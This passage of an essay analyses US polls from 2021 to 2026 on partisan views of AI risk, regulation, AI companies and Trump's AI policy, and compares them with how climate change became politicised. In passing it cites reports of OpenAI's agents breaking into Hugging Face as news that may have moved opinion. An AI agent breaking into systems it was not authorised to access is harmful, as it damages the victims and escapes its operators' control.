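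The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has the longest series, having asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*). Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in the government and in AI companies in 2024 and 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two University of Pennsylvania surveys, and more than nine in ten people in the second had also answered the first. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the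 University of Chicago.

Three comparisons come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). YouGov is a commercial firm that polls volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. Axios and the Harris Poll score the reputations of well-known companies every year. The last source, *Trump and AI* (2026), is one page of results from an online survey of likely voters. It does not name the pollster, so readers cannot check who paid for the survey or how the firm found its respondents.

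The gap in the table is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a positive number means Democrats were more worried or more critical. The two rows on the end of humanity compare liberals with conservatives instead of the parties. The rows on company reputations give differences in score, not in percentage points.

| Poll and date | Sample | What respondents said | Dem. % | Rep. % | Gap |
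|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The danger** | | | | | |
| Pew, 2021 and 2023, from Tech Brew | US adults | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | | | about −15 |
| Pew, June 2025, from Tech Brew | 5,023 adults | The same | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,519 adults | AI is risky for society (top two of five answers) | 49 | 47 | +2 |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42 (liberals) | 45 (conservatives) | −3 |
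| YouGov, September 2026 | US adults | The same | 61 (liberals) | 44 (conservatives) | +17 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 66 | +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 41 | 36 | +5 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Prioritise safety over innovation in AI | 80 | 73 | +7 |
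| YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | US adult citizens | AI's risks are very serious | 53 | 29 | +24 |
| Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76 | 54 | +22 |
| **Regulation** | | | | | |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US adults | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 54 | 70 | −16 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | The same | 74 | 61 | +13 |
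| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 | +24 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | The same | 80 | 58 | +22 |
| **Companies** | | | | | |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | US adults | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | The same | 65 | 53 | +12 |
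| Axios and Harris, 2024 and 2026 | US adults | OpenAI's reputation score | | | 1, then 12 |
| Axios and Harris, 2026 | US adults | Anthropic's reputation score | | | 1 |
| **Politicians** | | | | | |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adults | Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | 73 | 8 | +65 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86 | 18 | +68 |

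### Republicans worried first

When Hinton and AI lab leaders signed the extinction statement in 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. Pew had found the same gap in 2021. By June 2025, the gap had closed. Pew's question was about AI in daily life, however, and people can be concerned about that without expecting a catastrophe.

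Eom and colleagues asked more directly how risky AI would be for society. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers in October 2025, nine months into Trump's second term. Answers differed more by age, with 57 per cent of people aged 18 to 25 choosing one of the two highest levels of risk, compared with 44 per cent of those over 65. The survey introduced AI with examples such as self-driving cars and film recommendations, so few respondents were likely to be thinking of superintelligence. The parties differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans supported.

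YouGov's question about the end of humanity is the only one in the table that concerns extinction. Liberals became much more worried between 2023 and September 2026, while conservatives hardly changed. If conservatives had rejected the idea of extinction risk because they disliked Biden's advisers, Anthropic or the donors behind effective altruism, their concern should have fallen. However, reports of AI incidents may have alarmed conservatives while Trump reassured them, leaving their overall concern about the same. The gap between liberals and conservatives is probably wider than the gap between the parties, because it leaves out moderates.

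Liberals may have grown more worried because Trump had allied himself with the industry. That would also be a party effect, but it would differ from the one the endorsers' critics describe, because the partisan label would have come from politicians and executives who wanted AI to advance quickly. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, told Axios that Americans were choosing between AI as a benefactor and as a "broligarchy". But the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits over chatbots may also have worried liberals, and YouGov's percentages cannot separate these causes.

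The parties had begun to differ before Trump's posts. In an NBC poll reported earlier in 2026 and transcribed in Grabien's *Steve Kornacki*, more than three-quarters of Democrats were more worried than excited about advances in AI, while more than a third of Republicans were more excited. At most two-thirds of Republicans were therefore more worried, which puts the gap between the parties at about nine points or more. The gap was only five points on Annenberg's question about AI's impact on the country.

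Many people also have no settled opinion for a politician to change. Annenberg surveyed the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on AI's expected impact had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly. The changes reflect both real shifts in opinion and guesswork, so a difference of a few points between two polls means little.

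### The government of the day

Attitudes to regulating AI seem more partisan than attitudes to its danger, but part of the gap between the parties depends on who is president. In 2024, under Biden, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, Democrats' doubts had risen by 20 points and Republicans' had fallen by nine, making Democrats the more doubtful party. The question had not changed, so many respondents evidently took "the U.S. government" to mean the current administration.

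Democrats still had faith in regulation itself. Tech Brew reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, 54 per cent of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36 per cent trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54 per cent trusted the United States and about a third trusted the EU.

Annenberg's question about whether the government has done too little has the same weakness, because a Republican who answers "about the right amount" may only be expressing support for Trump. In June and July 2026, 31 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats gave that answer. Only 9 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too much, about the same share as among Democrats. Majorities in both parties wanted more regulation.

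The gap between the parties narrows when pollsters ask about a safeguard rather than the government's record. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stronger rules, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Labow reports that similar shares of each party called keeping AI under human control a high priority for the government. About eight in ten adults overall held this view, two weeks after Trump had called the danger a hoax.

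Republican opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas also rose between Annenberg's two surveys, from 39 to 54 per cent, while Trump was promoting their construction. Among Democrats it rose from 57 to 69 per cent. Opponents mostly give local reasons. When the University of Massachusetts asked people to explain their view in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment or natural resources and 13 per cent a general distrust of AI and the industry, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Still, the increase shows that many Republicans will disagree with Trump on an AI question when they expect to be harmed themselves.

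### Companies and their chiefs

Trust in AI companies did not differ by party in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were clearly more distrustful than Republicans. The Harris scores show the same change for OpenAI, which Republicans now rate 12 points higher than Democrats do, and Axios mentions widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X. The heads of those companies had moved closer to Trump, and Democrats may have been reacting to that.

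Anthropic is the exception, with a partisan gap of one point. That is surprising, because its fight with the Pentagon should have pleased Democrats and annoyed Republicans. Respondents may have known Anthropic for its products, or known too little about the dispute to take sides. Axios also reports that Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies for reputation, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) makes the second explanation plausible. Navigator, a progressive polling project, surveyed Americans from 1 to 5 October, three weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown made national news. 83 per cent still did not know who he was, and 65 per cent did not know Altman. More of those who knew each man disliked him than liked him. Amodei's endorsement can hardly have swayed many voters directly when so few knew of him.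 If he influenced public opinion, he probably did so through the journalists who reported his warning and the politicians who answered it.

Musk is different, because 92 per cent of Americans had an opinion of him. Thirty-six per cent viewed him favourably and 56 per cent unfavourably, but Republicans viewed him favourably by a margin of 31 points. His views on AI risk could therefore act as a party cue, if voters knew them.

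Questions about politicians produce the widest party gaps and reveal the least about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump than about any of seven other issues, but the difference was slight. The gap was 65 points on AI and, according to the center's party tables, 66 points on the cost of prescription drugs. On AI, 24 per cent expected Harris to have done about the same as Trump, the most for any issue, which is a better sign that AI lacked a clear party label.

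### Before and after 14 September

Trump's posts of 14 September offer something close to a natural experiment, an event that researchers did not arrange but can use to compare opinion before and after it, or between people who were exposed to it and people who were not. No endorser or critic of AI risk carries more weight with Republicans than Trump, and he stated his view on a known date. If voters take their opinions on AI from party leaders, Republicans should have become less worried relative to Democrats after that date.

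The comparison with Democrats matters because other news reached both parties. A report of an AI system breaking into a company might make everyone more anxious and hide the effect of Trump's words. Researchers can allow for this by measuring how much the partisan gap changed:

change in gap = (Democrats after − Republicans after) − (Democrats before − Republicans before)

The most closely matched questions available are about speed. YouGov asked in late May and early June whether AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC asked in late September whether it was developing too quickly. The gap between the parties grew from 5 to 22 points, mostly because the share of Republicans who thought so fell from 66 to 54 per cent, while the share of Democrats rose from 71 to 76. Judging by the two polls' published margins of error and the likely number of partisans in each, this 17-point increase could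 be off by about 10 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Differences between the pollsters could still explain part of the change. About 12 per cent of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three answers about speed, whereas nearly all of AP-NORC's chose one. YouGov found 71 per cent saying "too fast" to a similar question in early May, and 65 per cent three weeks later. Such differences affect the overall share saying "too fast" more than the gap between the parties, but they may not affect both parties equally.

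Between June and late September, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, Amodei and Altman asked for a slowdown, and Sanders and Casar presented their ban on superintelligence the day before AP-NORC began interviewing. Republicans may have reacted against the executives or against Sanders, a socialist, with or without Trump's encouragement. Or they may have begun to differ from Democrats in July, two months before the posts. YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September found a 24-point gap between the parties in the share who called AI's risks very serious, which is consistent with a division by then but does not show when it began.

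*Trump and AI*, by contrast, found only a small gap between the parties. In its survey on 15 and 16 September, just after the posts, 73 per cent of Republicans said they prioritised safety over innovation, seven points fewer than Democrats. Many Republicans had not adopted Trump's position. While 77 per cent approved of his performance as president, 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure. More Republicans thought he put innovation first (42 per cent) than safety (28 per cent).

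One or two days may have been too short for Republicans to hear about the posts and change their minds. Also, few people oppose "safety". A voter who wants to protect children from chatbots can choose it and still agree with Trump that an AI takeover is a hoax. The seven-point gap is therefore compatible with AP-NORC's 22-point gap.

Trump posted halfway through the Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, so the poll cannot show opinion either before or after his post. It is more useful for showing where the parties disagreed. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead over China. Similarly,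 *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Republicans in an AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to stress competition with countries like China, so a Republican can accept the danger and still reject a slowdown.

Navigator asked the same question more than once. Republicans with a favourable view of AI outnumbered those with an unfavourable view by 17 points in December 2025, trailed them by one point in September 2026, and led again by 15 in early October. Even if every September respondent answered before Trump's posts, he may not have caused the recovery. With 400 Republicans in each survey, chance alone could produce a change of up to about 13 points, and this one was 16. Opinion also improved among other Americans, and Trump's posts seem unlikely to have won over Democrats. AI's net favourability rose ten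 points overall, and if two-fifths of the sample were Republicans, they account for only about six of those points.

The posts also reached fewer people than their coverage in Washington suggests. Fifty-nine per cent of Navigator's respondents had heard little or nothing about Trump's later meeting with AI executives and his order renaming the technology, so those events could have given them little or no party cue to follow.

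### Trump's ratings and the parties' ratings

Several pollsters asked about approval of Trump's handling of AI before and after 14 September, which might seem to make it a simpler test. YouGov's *Trump Issue Handling* (2026) gives figures for January. UMass Poll released its figures on the day of the posts, so its respondents had answered earlier. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters from November. The last column of the table excludes respondents who expressed no opinion.

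| Poll, 2026 | Approve % | Disapprove % | Approve, of those with an opinion % |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 16–22 January | 26 | 42 | 38 |
| UMass Poll, released 14 September | 23 | 57 | 29 |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 19 | 52 | 27 |
| Ortutay and Sanders, 24–28 September | 31 | 67 | 32 |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | 33 | 52 | 39 |
| EconoTimes, November | 26 | 56 | 32 |

Across all six polls, between 27 and 39 per cent of people with an opinion sided with Trump on AI, and the figures after 14 September cover the same range as those before it. The first column shows his approval rising from 19 to 31 per cent in under two weeks, but most of that rise disappears in the last column, because 29 per cent of voters in *Trump and AI* said they were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose a side. The UMass question also asked whether Trump had handled AI well or poorly,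 not whether people approved.

Ratings of the parties on AI are also hard to compare. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which 42 per cent of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 per cent trusted Democrats more. The newspaper published the poll the morning after Trump's posts, so most of the interviews must have taken place before them. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage, and in October Navigator put them ahead by 32 per cent to 23.

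The polls do not establish that the posts ended the Republicans' lead. That lead was within the first poll's margin of error, and 82 per cent of its respondents picked a party. Navigator let respondents say that they trusted neither party or did not know, and 44 per cent did. It also asked about "Trump and Republicans", which probably put off voters who like the party better than the president. An AP-NORC poll conducted between those two found the parties almost tied, with 23 per cent trusting Democrats more, 21 per cent Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

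By the end of September, polls showed that the parties had moved apart on the pace and seriousness of AI, but no survey separates the effect of Trump's posts from that of other events that summer. Even after the posts, 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

### "Could", "likely" and "will"

Wording affects answers about extinction even more than answers about Trump. In September, 63 per cent of Politico's respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument in which 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought extinction was likely. When YouGov tested a statement adapted from Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence, 22 per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed.

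The last two polls date from around the start of June, and the questions differ too much to show that fear of extinction had more than doubled by September. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could consistently answer yes to Politico's question and no to the other two. Anyone can therefore quote a sound poll to present the public as either alarmed or calm.

The answer "too fast" is even vaguer, because pollsters who ask about AI's pace combine fears about work, friendship and killer robots into one percentage. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, though he also brought up *The Terminator*. Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, worried that AI could make people lazy but was not bothered by its speed. The 22-point partisan gap may therefore reflect disagreement about jobs or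 regulation as much as about catastrophe.

Pollsters also define party membership differently. Pew and Annenberg count independents who lean towards a party as members of it. YouGov reports independents separately, so its Democrats and Republicans are probably more committed and further apart. This could explain some of the difference between Pew's 2025 poll, which found the parties level, and YouGov's 2026 poll, which found a 24-point gap.

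### Why worried voters vote on other things

Americans can broadly agree that AI is dangerous and still give it little weight when they vote. Jain found that only 6 per cent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues, even though 27 per cent thought it would probably cause human extinction. Twenty-five per cent of all voters thought this but did not put AI in their top two.

By subtraction, about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top issues. Roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5 per cent of all other voters. Those who expected extinction were therefore hardly any more likely to treat AI as a priority, although the published percentages are rounded and the true difference could be a little larger or smaller. Most voters who ranked AI highly must have had another reason, such as jobs.

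Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI and robots are already in use. He compares the issue to abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. By that comparison, the 6 per cent could rise quickly after a serious AI incident.

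The question also keeps the figure low by limiting voters to two choices, so they have to weigh AI against the cost of living. In YouGov's poll from the same week, 32 per cent named inflation and prices as their most important issue. The NBC exit poll in November, in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, required no such comparison. A ranking better shows what voters will give up for an issue.

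Voters who cannot tell the parties apart on AI also have little reason to choose a candidate because of it. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, while roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. In Navigator's poll, 44 per cent trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26 per cent on jobs and the economy and 20 per cent on immigration.

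The public's limited attention to AI risk may in turn have helped keep the parties in agreement. People who seldom think about an issue often don't know what their party's leaders say about it, so they answer survey questions from their own experience or from films. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on Annenberg's survey in the spring, said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". If AI becomes a main issue in the next presidential election, more voters will learn where their party stands, and the gaps that opened in 2026 could widen even without new information about the danger.

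## How far the climate change comparison holds

Climate change shows how far partisan gaps can widen. In a 2015 Gallup poll, 89 per cent of Democrats expected global warming to happen within their lifetime, compared with 37 per cent of Republicans. Four in ten conservative Republicans thought it would never happen. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, contrasts this with a time when the two parties passed environmental laws together. In 1970 the Senate passed amendments to the Clean Air Act without any votes against, and only one House member declined to support them. In 1990 the House passed further amendments, which covered acid rain and the ozone layer among other issues, by 401 votes to 25.

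Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, cosponsored the 1990 amendments. In February 2015, as chairman of the Senate's environment committee, he tossed a snowball across the Senate floor to mock warnings about warming. He also recalled an igloo his family had built five years earlier and named "Al Gore's New Home". People often blame the split on Gore, the Democratic politician who became the world's best-known climate campaigner. If one famous ally can drive half the country away from a scientific finding, people who warn about AI should be careful whom they recruit.

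### Did Al Gore cause the split?

Gore was vice president from 1993 to 2001 and helped negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on greenhouse gas emissions. He lost the 2000 presidential election by a few hundred votes in Florida. In 2006 he presented the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, and the next year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize. According to the common account, Republicans turned against his cause because they disliked him.

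Some evidence supports this. In September 1995 the United Nations climate panel reported a new consensus that global warming was real and that humans were causing it. Two years later the Clinton administration campaigned for the Kyoto treaty. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) compared surveys from before and after that campaign. Overall opinion barely changed, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans widened. The science had not changed in those months, so politics is the likelier cause. But opponents of the treaty were also advertising heavily, and the surveys cannot separate their influence from Clinton and Gore's.

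The dates fit the story less well. Conservatives began fighting limits on emissions around 1990, before Gore joined Clinton's ticket. Democrats had doubts too. In July 1997 the Senate declared by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that spared developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

Many leading Republicans also accepted the science after Gore's film came out. Jaffe (2018) found that leaders of both parties still agreed about global warming in 2008, when John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, proposed a cap on emissions. That year Gore's climate campaign ran an advertisement in which Nancy Pelosi and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, sat together on a love seat and urged action. Gingrich disavowed the advertisement in 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *The love seat* attributes the breakdown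 of this agreement to political extremism and larger donations from fossil fuel companies to Republican candidates.

Gore had been famous for years by 2008, so his fame alone cannot explain why the agreement collapsed soon afterwards. A better explanation is that Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress that November. The House passed a bill to cap emissions the following June, which gave Republicans specific legislation to oppose.

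Voters needed time to learn where the parties stood. *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that party became a steadily better predictor of concern about the environment. The partisan division seemed to appear only as people learned about the subject and became familiar with leaders' positions.

### Democratic messages came first

*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) tested whether Republicans turned against climate science in a backlash against the Democrats who championed it.

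The two researchers first needed a continuous record of climate scepticism. Pollsters had asked many different questions at irregular intervals, so the researchers combined nearly 200 polls into one index, with quarterly figures for 2001 to 2014 and annual figures for 1986 to 2014. Such an index usually compares each question only with earlier uses of the same question. If scepticism rises by 4 points on each of two firms' questions, the index rises, even when the firms report very different levels.

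They then used software to search news coverage for possible causes of scepticism, including messages from Democratic and Republican politicians, and turned each into a series over time. With both records in hand, they could ask which moved first. The standard method is a Granger test, which checks whether the past of one series helps to predict another. In its simplest form:

scepticism now = *a* + *b* × (scepticism last quarter) + *c* × (Democratic messages last quarter) + error

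If *c* is clearly above zero, scepticism tended to rise after quarters with many Democratic messages, by more than its past levels would predict. Researchers also run the test in reverse to check whether politicians were reacting to the polls. Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic messages preceded Republican scepticism. Republican politicians' messages also mattered, but scepticism followed the Democrats' messages more closely, even among Republican voters.

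In an earlier count of news stories, published in 2018, Merkley and Stecula found that messages about climate change from Republican politicians were rarer than most people assumed, while Democrats spoke often and consistently. Republicans who read the news, and who would be expected to take their opinions from their own party, therefore had a clearer idea of what Democrats thought.

Democratic speeches came first, but they may not have caused all of the effect the researchers attribute to them. Democrats probably talked about climate most when they had a treaty or a bill to promote, which is also when companies had most reason to fight back, so corporate campaigns may have caused some of it. The researchers used news coverage to measure several possible causes, but donations and private lobbying seldom appear there.

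For this reason Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned party cues to 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They concluded that cues from the opposing party deserve more attention than scholars had given them. The experiment shows that backlash can happen, but it doesn't measure how much backlash contributed to a change over two decades.

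The same pattern appears outside climate politics. In *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, Coppock (2025) reanalysed the experiments in a book he was reviewing unfavourably. When participants learned that a party supported a policy, its voters liked the policy more and the party's opponents liked it less.

Merkley and Stecula's measure covers Democratic politicians in general, so it doesn't show whether Gore himself influenced Republicans. He was one outspoken Democrat among hundreds, and Republicans could have reacted to the others without him.

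### Why evolution was different

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) examined whether conservatives simply distrust scientists, whoever speaks for them, by comparing climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. In the 1990s, conservatives who followed politics closely were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about global warming. Once the media presented global warming as a partisan issue, following the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservative doubt. Following the news made no difference to conservatives' views on evolution.

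Tesler also compared countries, and the United States was the only one where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' doubts about climate change and liberals' belief in it. In a national survey experiment, he found that Americans would doubt man-made warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that growing agreement in Congress about evolution would not change their views on it.

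AI risk is closer to climate change than to evolution in that hardly anyone learned an opinion about superintelligence from their parents or clergy, so politicians have more room to shape public opinion. Tesler's comparison of countries also suggests that a party split over AI in the United States need not spread to Britain or Germany.

### The case against industry and Republican leaders

Tesler's experiment points to Republican leaders, while Merkley and Stecula stress Democrats. Many scholars of climate politics mainly blame Republicans and the companies allied with them. In the 1990s opponents of the Kyoto treaty attacked the science as well as the cost. By 2002 political consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters, as Guber recounts. By 2013 the two parties' average scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental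 group that rates members of Congress on their votes, were more than 70 points apart. In 2015 all 182 members of Congress who denied or questioned human-caused warming were Republicans. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, found that the divide was still widening.

Oreskes and Conway (2022) describe a "crisis of conservative trust in science" and trace it to long business campaigns against government regulation. Conservative media may have added to this distrust. Common Dreams (2013) reported a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, carried out in 2008 and 2011. People who followed Fox News and the radio host Rush Limbaugh trusted scientists less and were therefore less likely to believe in warming. People who used other news media trusted scientists more. But this difference may arise because sceptics choose to watch Fox.

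Both accounts could be true, since Democrats put climate bills in the news, and companies and Republican leaders gave voters reasons to reject them. But they have different implications for campaigners. If the harm came mainly from backlash to Democrats, they would have done better to let others speak, but if it came mainly from industry, their silence would only have left opponents' arguments unanswered.

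Neither account explains why some Republicans later moved back. The Voter Study Group's *Degrees of Change* (2020) found that Republicans had become more certain since 2011 that warming was happening and was serious, though no more likely to think that humans caused it. This happened even though Democrats kept talking about climate and Trump had called climate change a hoax. Attitudes to a partisan issue can therefore still change, at least on the parts that people can see for themselves.

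### Seventy real articles

Most experiments on party cues use short, invented texts that state which party supports a proposal more plainly than news does. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) sampled 70 published articles about political proposals and tested versions with and without party cues on representative samples of Americans, 12,177 people in all. The cues had mostly modest effects on what readers thought of the policies.

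Real articles contain more information about the policy than invented texts do, and their cues are subtler and more ambiguous. Osmundsen presented an earlier design of the same kind in *Do Party Cues Matter in Real-World News?*, with 80 Associated Press articles and 8,000 participants. He warned that results from invented texts vary widely with details such as how difficult the issue is and how divided the parties' leaders are. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* describes two more large experiments, which suggest that people who know more about a policy rely less on party loyalty.

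In Verasight's poll, Sanders' name lowered Republican support for a plan on AI companies' stock, but participants read only a brief description. Support might have fallen less if they had read a full article about who would own the stock and why.

Skytte's result doesn't rule out large effects over time. If each month's news moved Republican opinion by 1 point and a fifth of the accumulated effect faded each month, the total would level off at 5 points, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. Merkley and Stecula's series cover effects that built up over years, whereas Skytte measured the effect of a single reading. Many of his participants must also have known the parties' positions already. If "Republicans oppose the bill" were deleted from an article about abortion, most readers would still know it. Fewer people know where the parties stand on AI, so they could learn more from the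 same words.

### Four conditions, checked for AI

The climate research suggests that an issue is likely to divide the parties when leaders of one party adopt it as their cause, leaders of the other oppose it, a costly remedy threatens an industry, and news reports keep repeating each party's position.

At the end of 2026, no Democrat was as closely identified with AI risk as Gore had been with climate change. Sanders came closest, but other Democrats had competing plans, and some had sided with the industry. Democrats also talked about jobs, electricity bills and billionaires as much as about catastrophe. Republicans who dislike Sanders may learn that he wants to rein in AI companies without learning that he fears AI could cause human extinction.

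Opposition from the other party's leader is much clearer. Trump calls AI risk a hoax, as he does climate change, which many Republican leaders took years to call a hoax. But he also signed a safety accord with AI companies, and some well-known Republicans kept warning about AI. Republican voters therefore heard a less uniform message about AI from their own side than they would have heard about climate in 2015.

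*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* compares the first solutions proposed for each problem. These were drastic cuts in energy use for climate change and a halt to the development of advanced models for AI, and both would be very burdensome. Solar panels later made it cheaper to cut emissions, and better techniques for controlling AI might make AI safety cheaper too, though only after sustained work. Until then, some companies would lose their main product under a law like the Sanders and Casar bill, and the industry has already raised large sums to influence elections.

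News coverage is the hardest condition to check, because nobody seems to have counted party cues in AI news as Merkley and Stecula did for climate news. In September 2026, Trump's posts and the Sanders bill put party labels into AI headlines within ten days of each other. This condition will soon hold if editors keep framing the subject as Trump against Sanders, but it may not if they lead with the next break-in by an AI agent.

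### Distrusted by both sides

Scientists were the main messengers on climate change, and conservatives came to distrust them. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) measured whether the same had happened to AI scientists. Representative samples of 1,538 to 1,716 American adults answered 13 questions about each field, such as whether its scientists were competent, shared respondents' values and avoided unintended consequences. Scores run from 1 to 5, with higher scores more favourable. The table's second column gives the difference between liberals' and conservatives' overall scores, and the third shows how much of the variation between individuals could be accounted for by ideology.

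| Field and year of survey | Liberal–conservative difference | Variation linked to ideology | Trustworthiness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate science, 2023 | 1.32 | 31% | 3.62 |
| Science in general, 2024 | 0.85 | 20% | 3.60 |
| Science in general, 2025 | 0.85 | 17% | 3.56 |
| AI science, 2024 | 0.48 | 7% | 2.99 |
| AI science, 2025 | 0.28 | 2% | 2.97 |

Americans trusted AI scientists much less than climate scientists, but liberals and conservatives nearly agreed about AI scientists. The ideological difference was almost five times as large for climate science as for AI science in 2025. Watching Fox News was associated with lower ratings of climate scientists, but by 2025 it had no clear link with ratings of AI scientists. Ideology also predicted support for government funding of climate research, but not of AI research.

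AI scientists scored worst on unintended consequences, at 2.33. They scored 2.67 on sharing the respondent's values, while climate scientists scored 3.31. ChatGPT's spread did not improve AI scientists' reputation between 2024 and 2025.

The last of these surveys took place in February 2025, long before Trump's posts. Walter wrote in *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* that AI had not become politicised, "at least not yet". Later polls found wider party gaps on AI's pace and risks, and the gap in ratings of AI scientists may have widened too.

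### Who can still persuade whom

The choice of messenger depends on whether AI still resembles the AI rows in that table or has begun to resemble the climate row. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders ran nine similar survey experiments on international issues, including climate change, the rise of China and the use of military force. In each, they presented a view that many experts held and attributed it to a non-partisan, Republican or Democratic expert.

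Every messenger, even an expert from the opposing party, moved opinion towards the experts' view on issues that had not divided the parties and where much of the public did not yet share that view. On issues that had divided the parties, people resisted non-partisan experts and listened only to their own side, so the message drove the parties further apart.

If AI risk still does not divide the parties, Hinton can persuade Republicans, and even a Democratic senator might. Campaigners could then choose speakers for their knowledge and manner, and a signature from Bannon would add little. If AI risk has become partisan, as climate change has, Hinton loses that advantage, and campaigners need Republicans to address Republicans. They would be wise to recruit some before they need them, since politicians risk less by signing a letter while their party is undecided.

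But Guisinger and Saunders deliberately chose issues on which experts largely agreed. AI experts disagree, so a Republican who distrusts Hinton can cite LeCun. Messengers may also have little room to change opinion on whether catastrophe is possible, because most Americans in Politico's September poll already thought it was. A messenger who fails to raise that share may be speaking mostly to people who already agree with him.

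The public's low ratings of AI scientists could even help those who warn about AI. People's main complaint is that AI science has unintended consequences, which is roughly what Hinton says about his own field. Listeners may trust him more as a critic of his profession than as a member of it. A general or a pastor avoids the distrust of AI scientists but has to persuade people that he understands the subject.

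### Where the comparison fails

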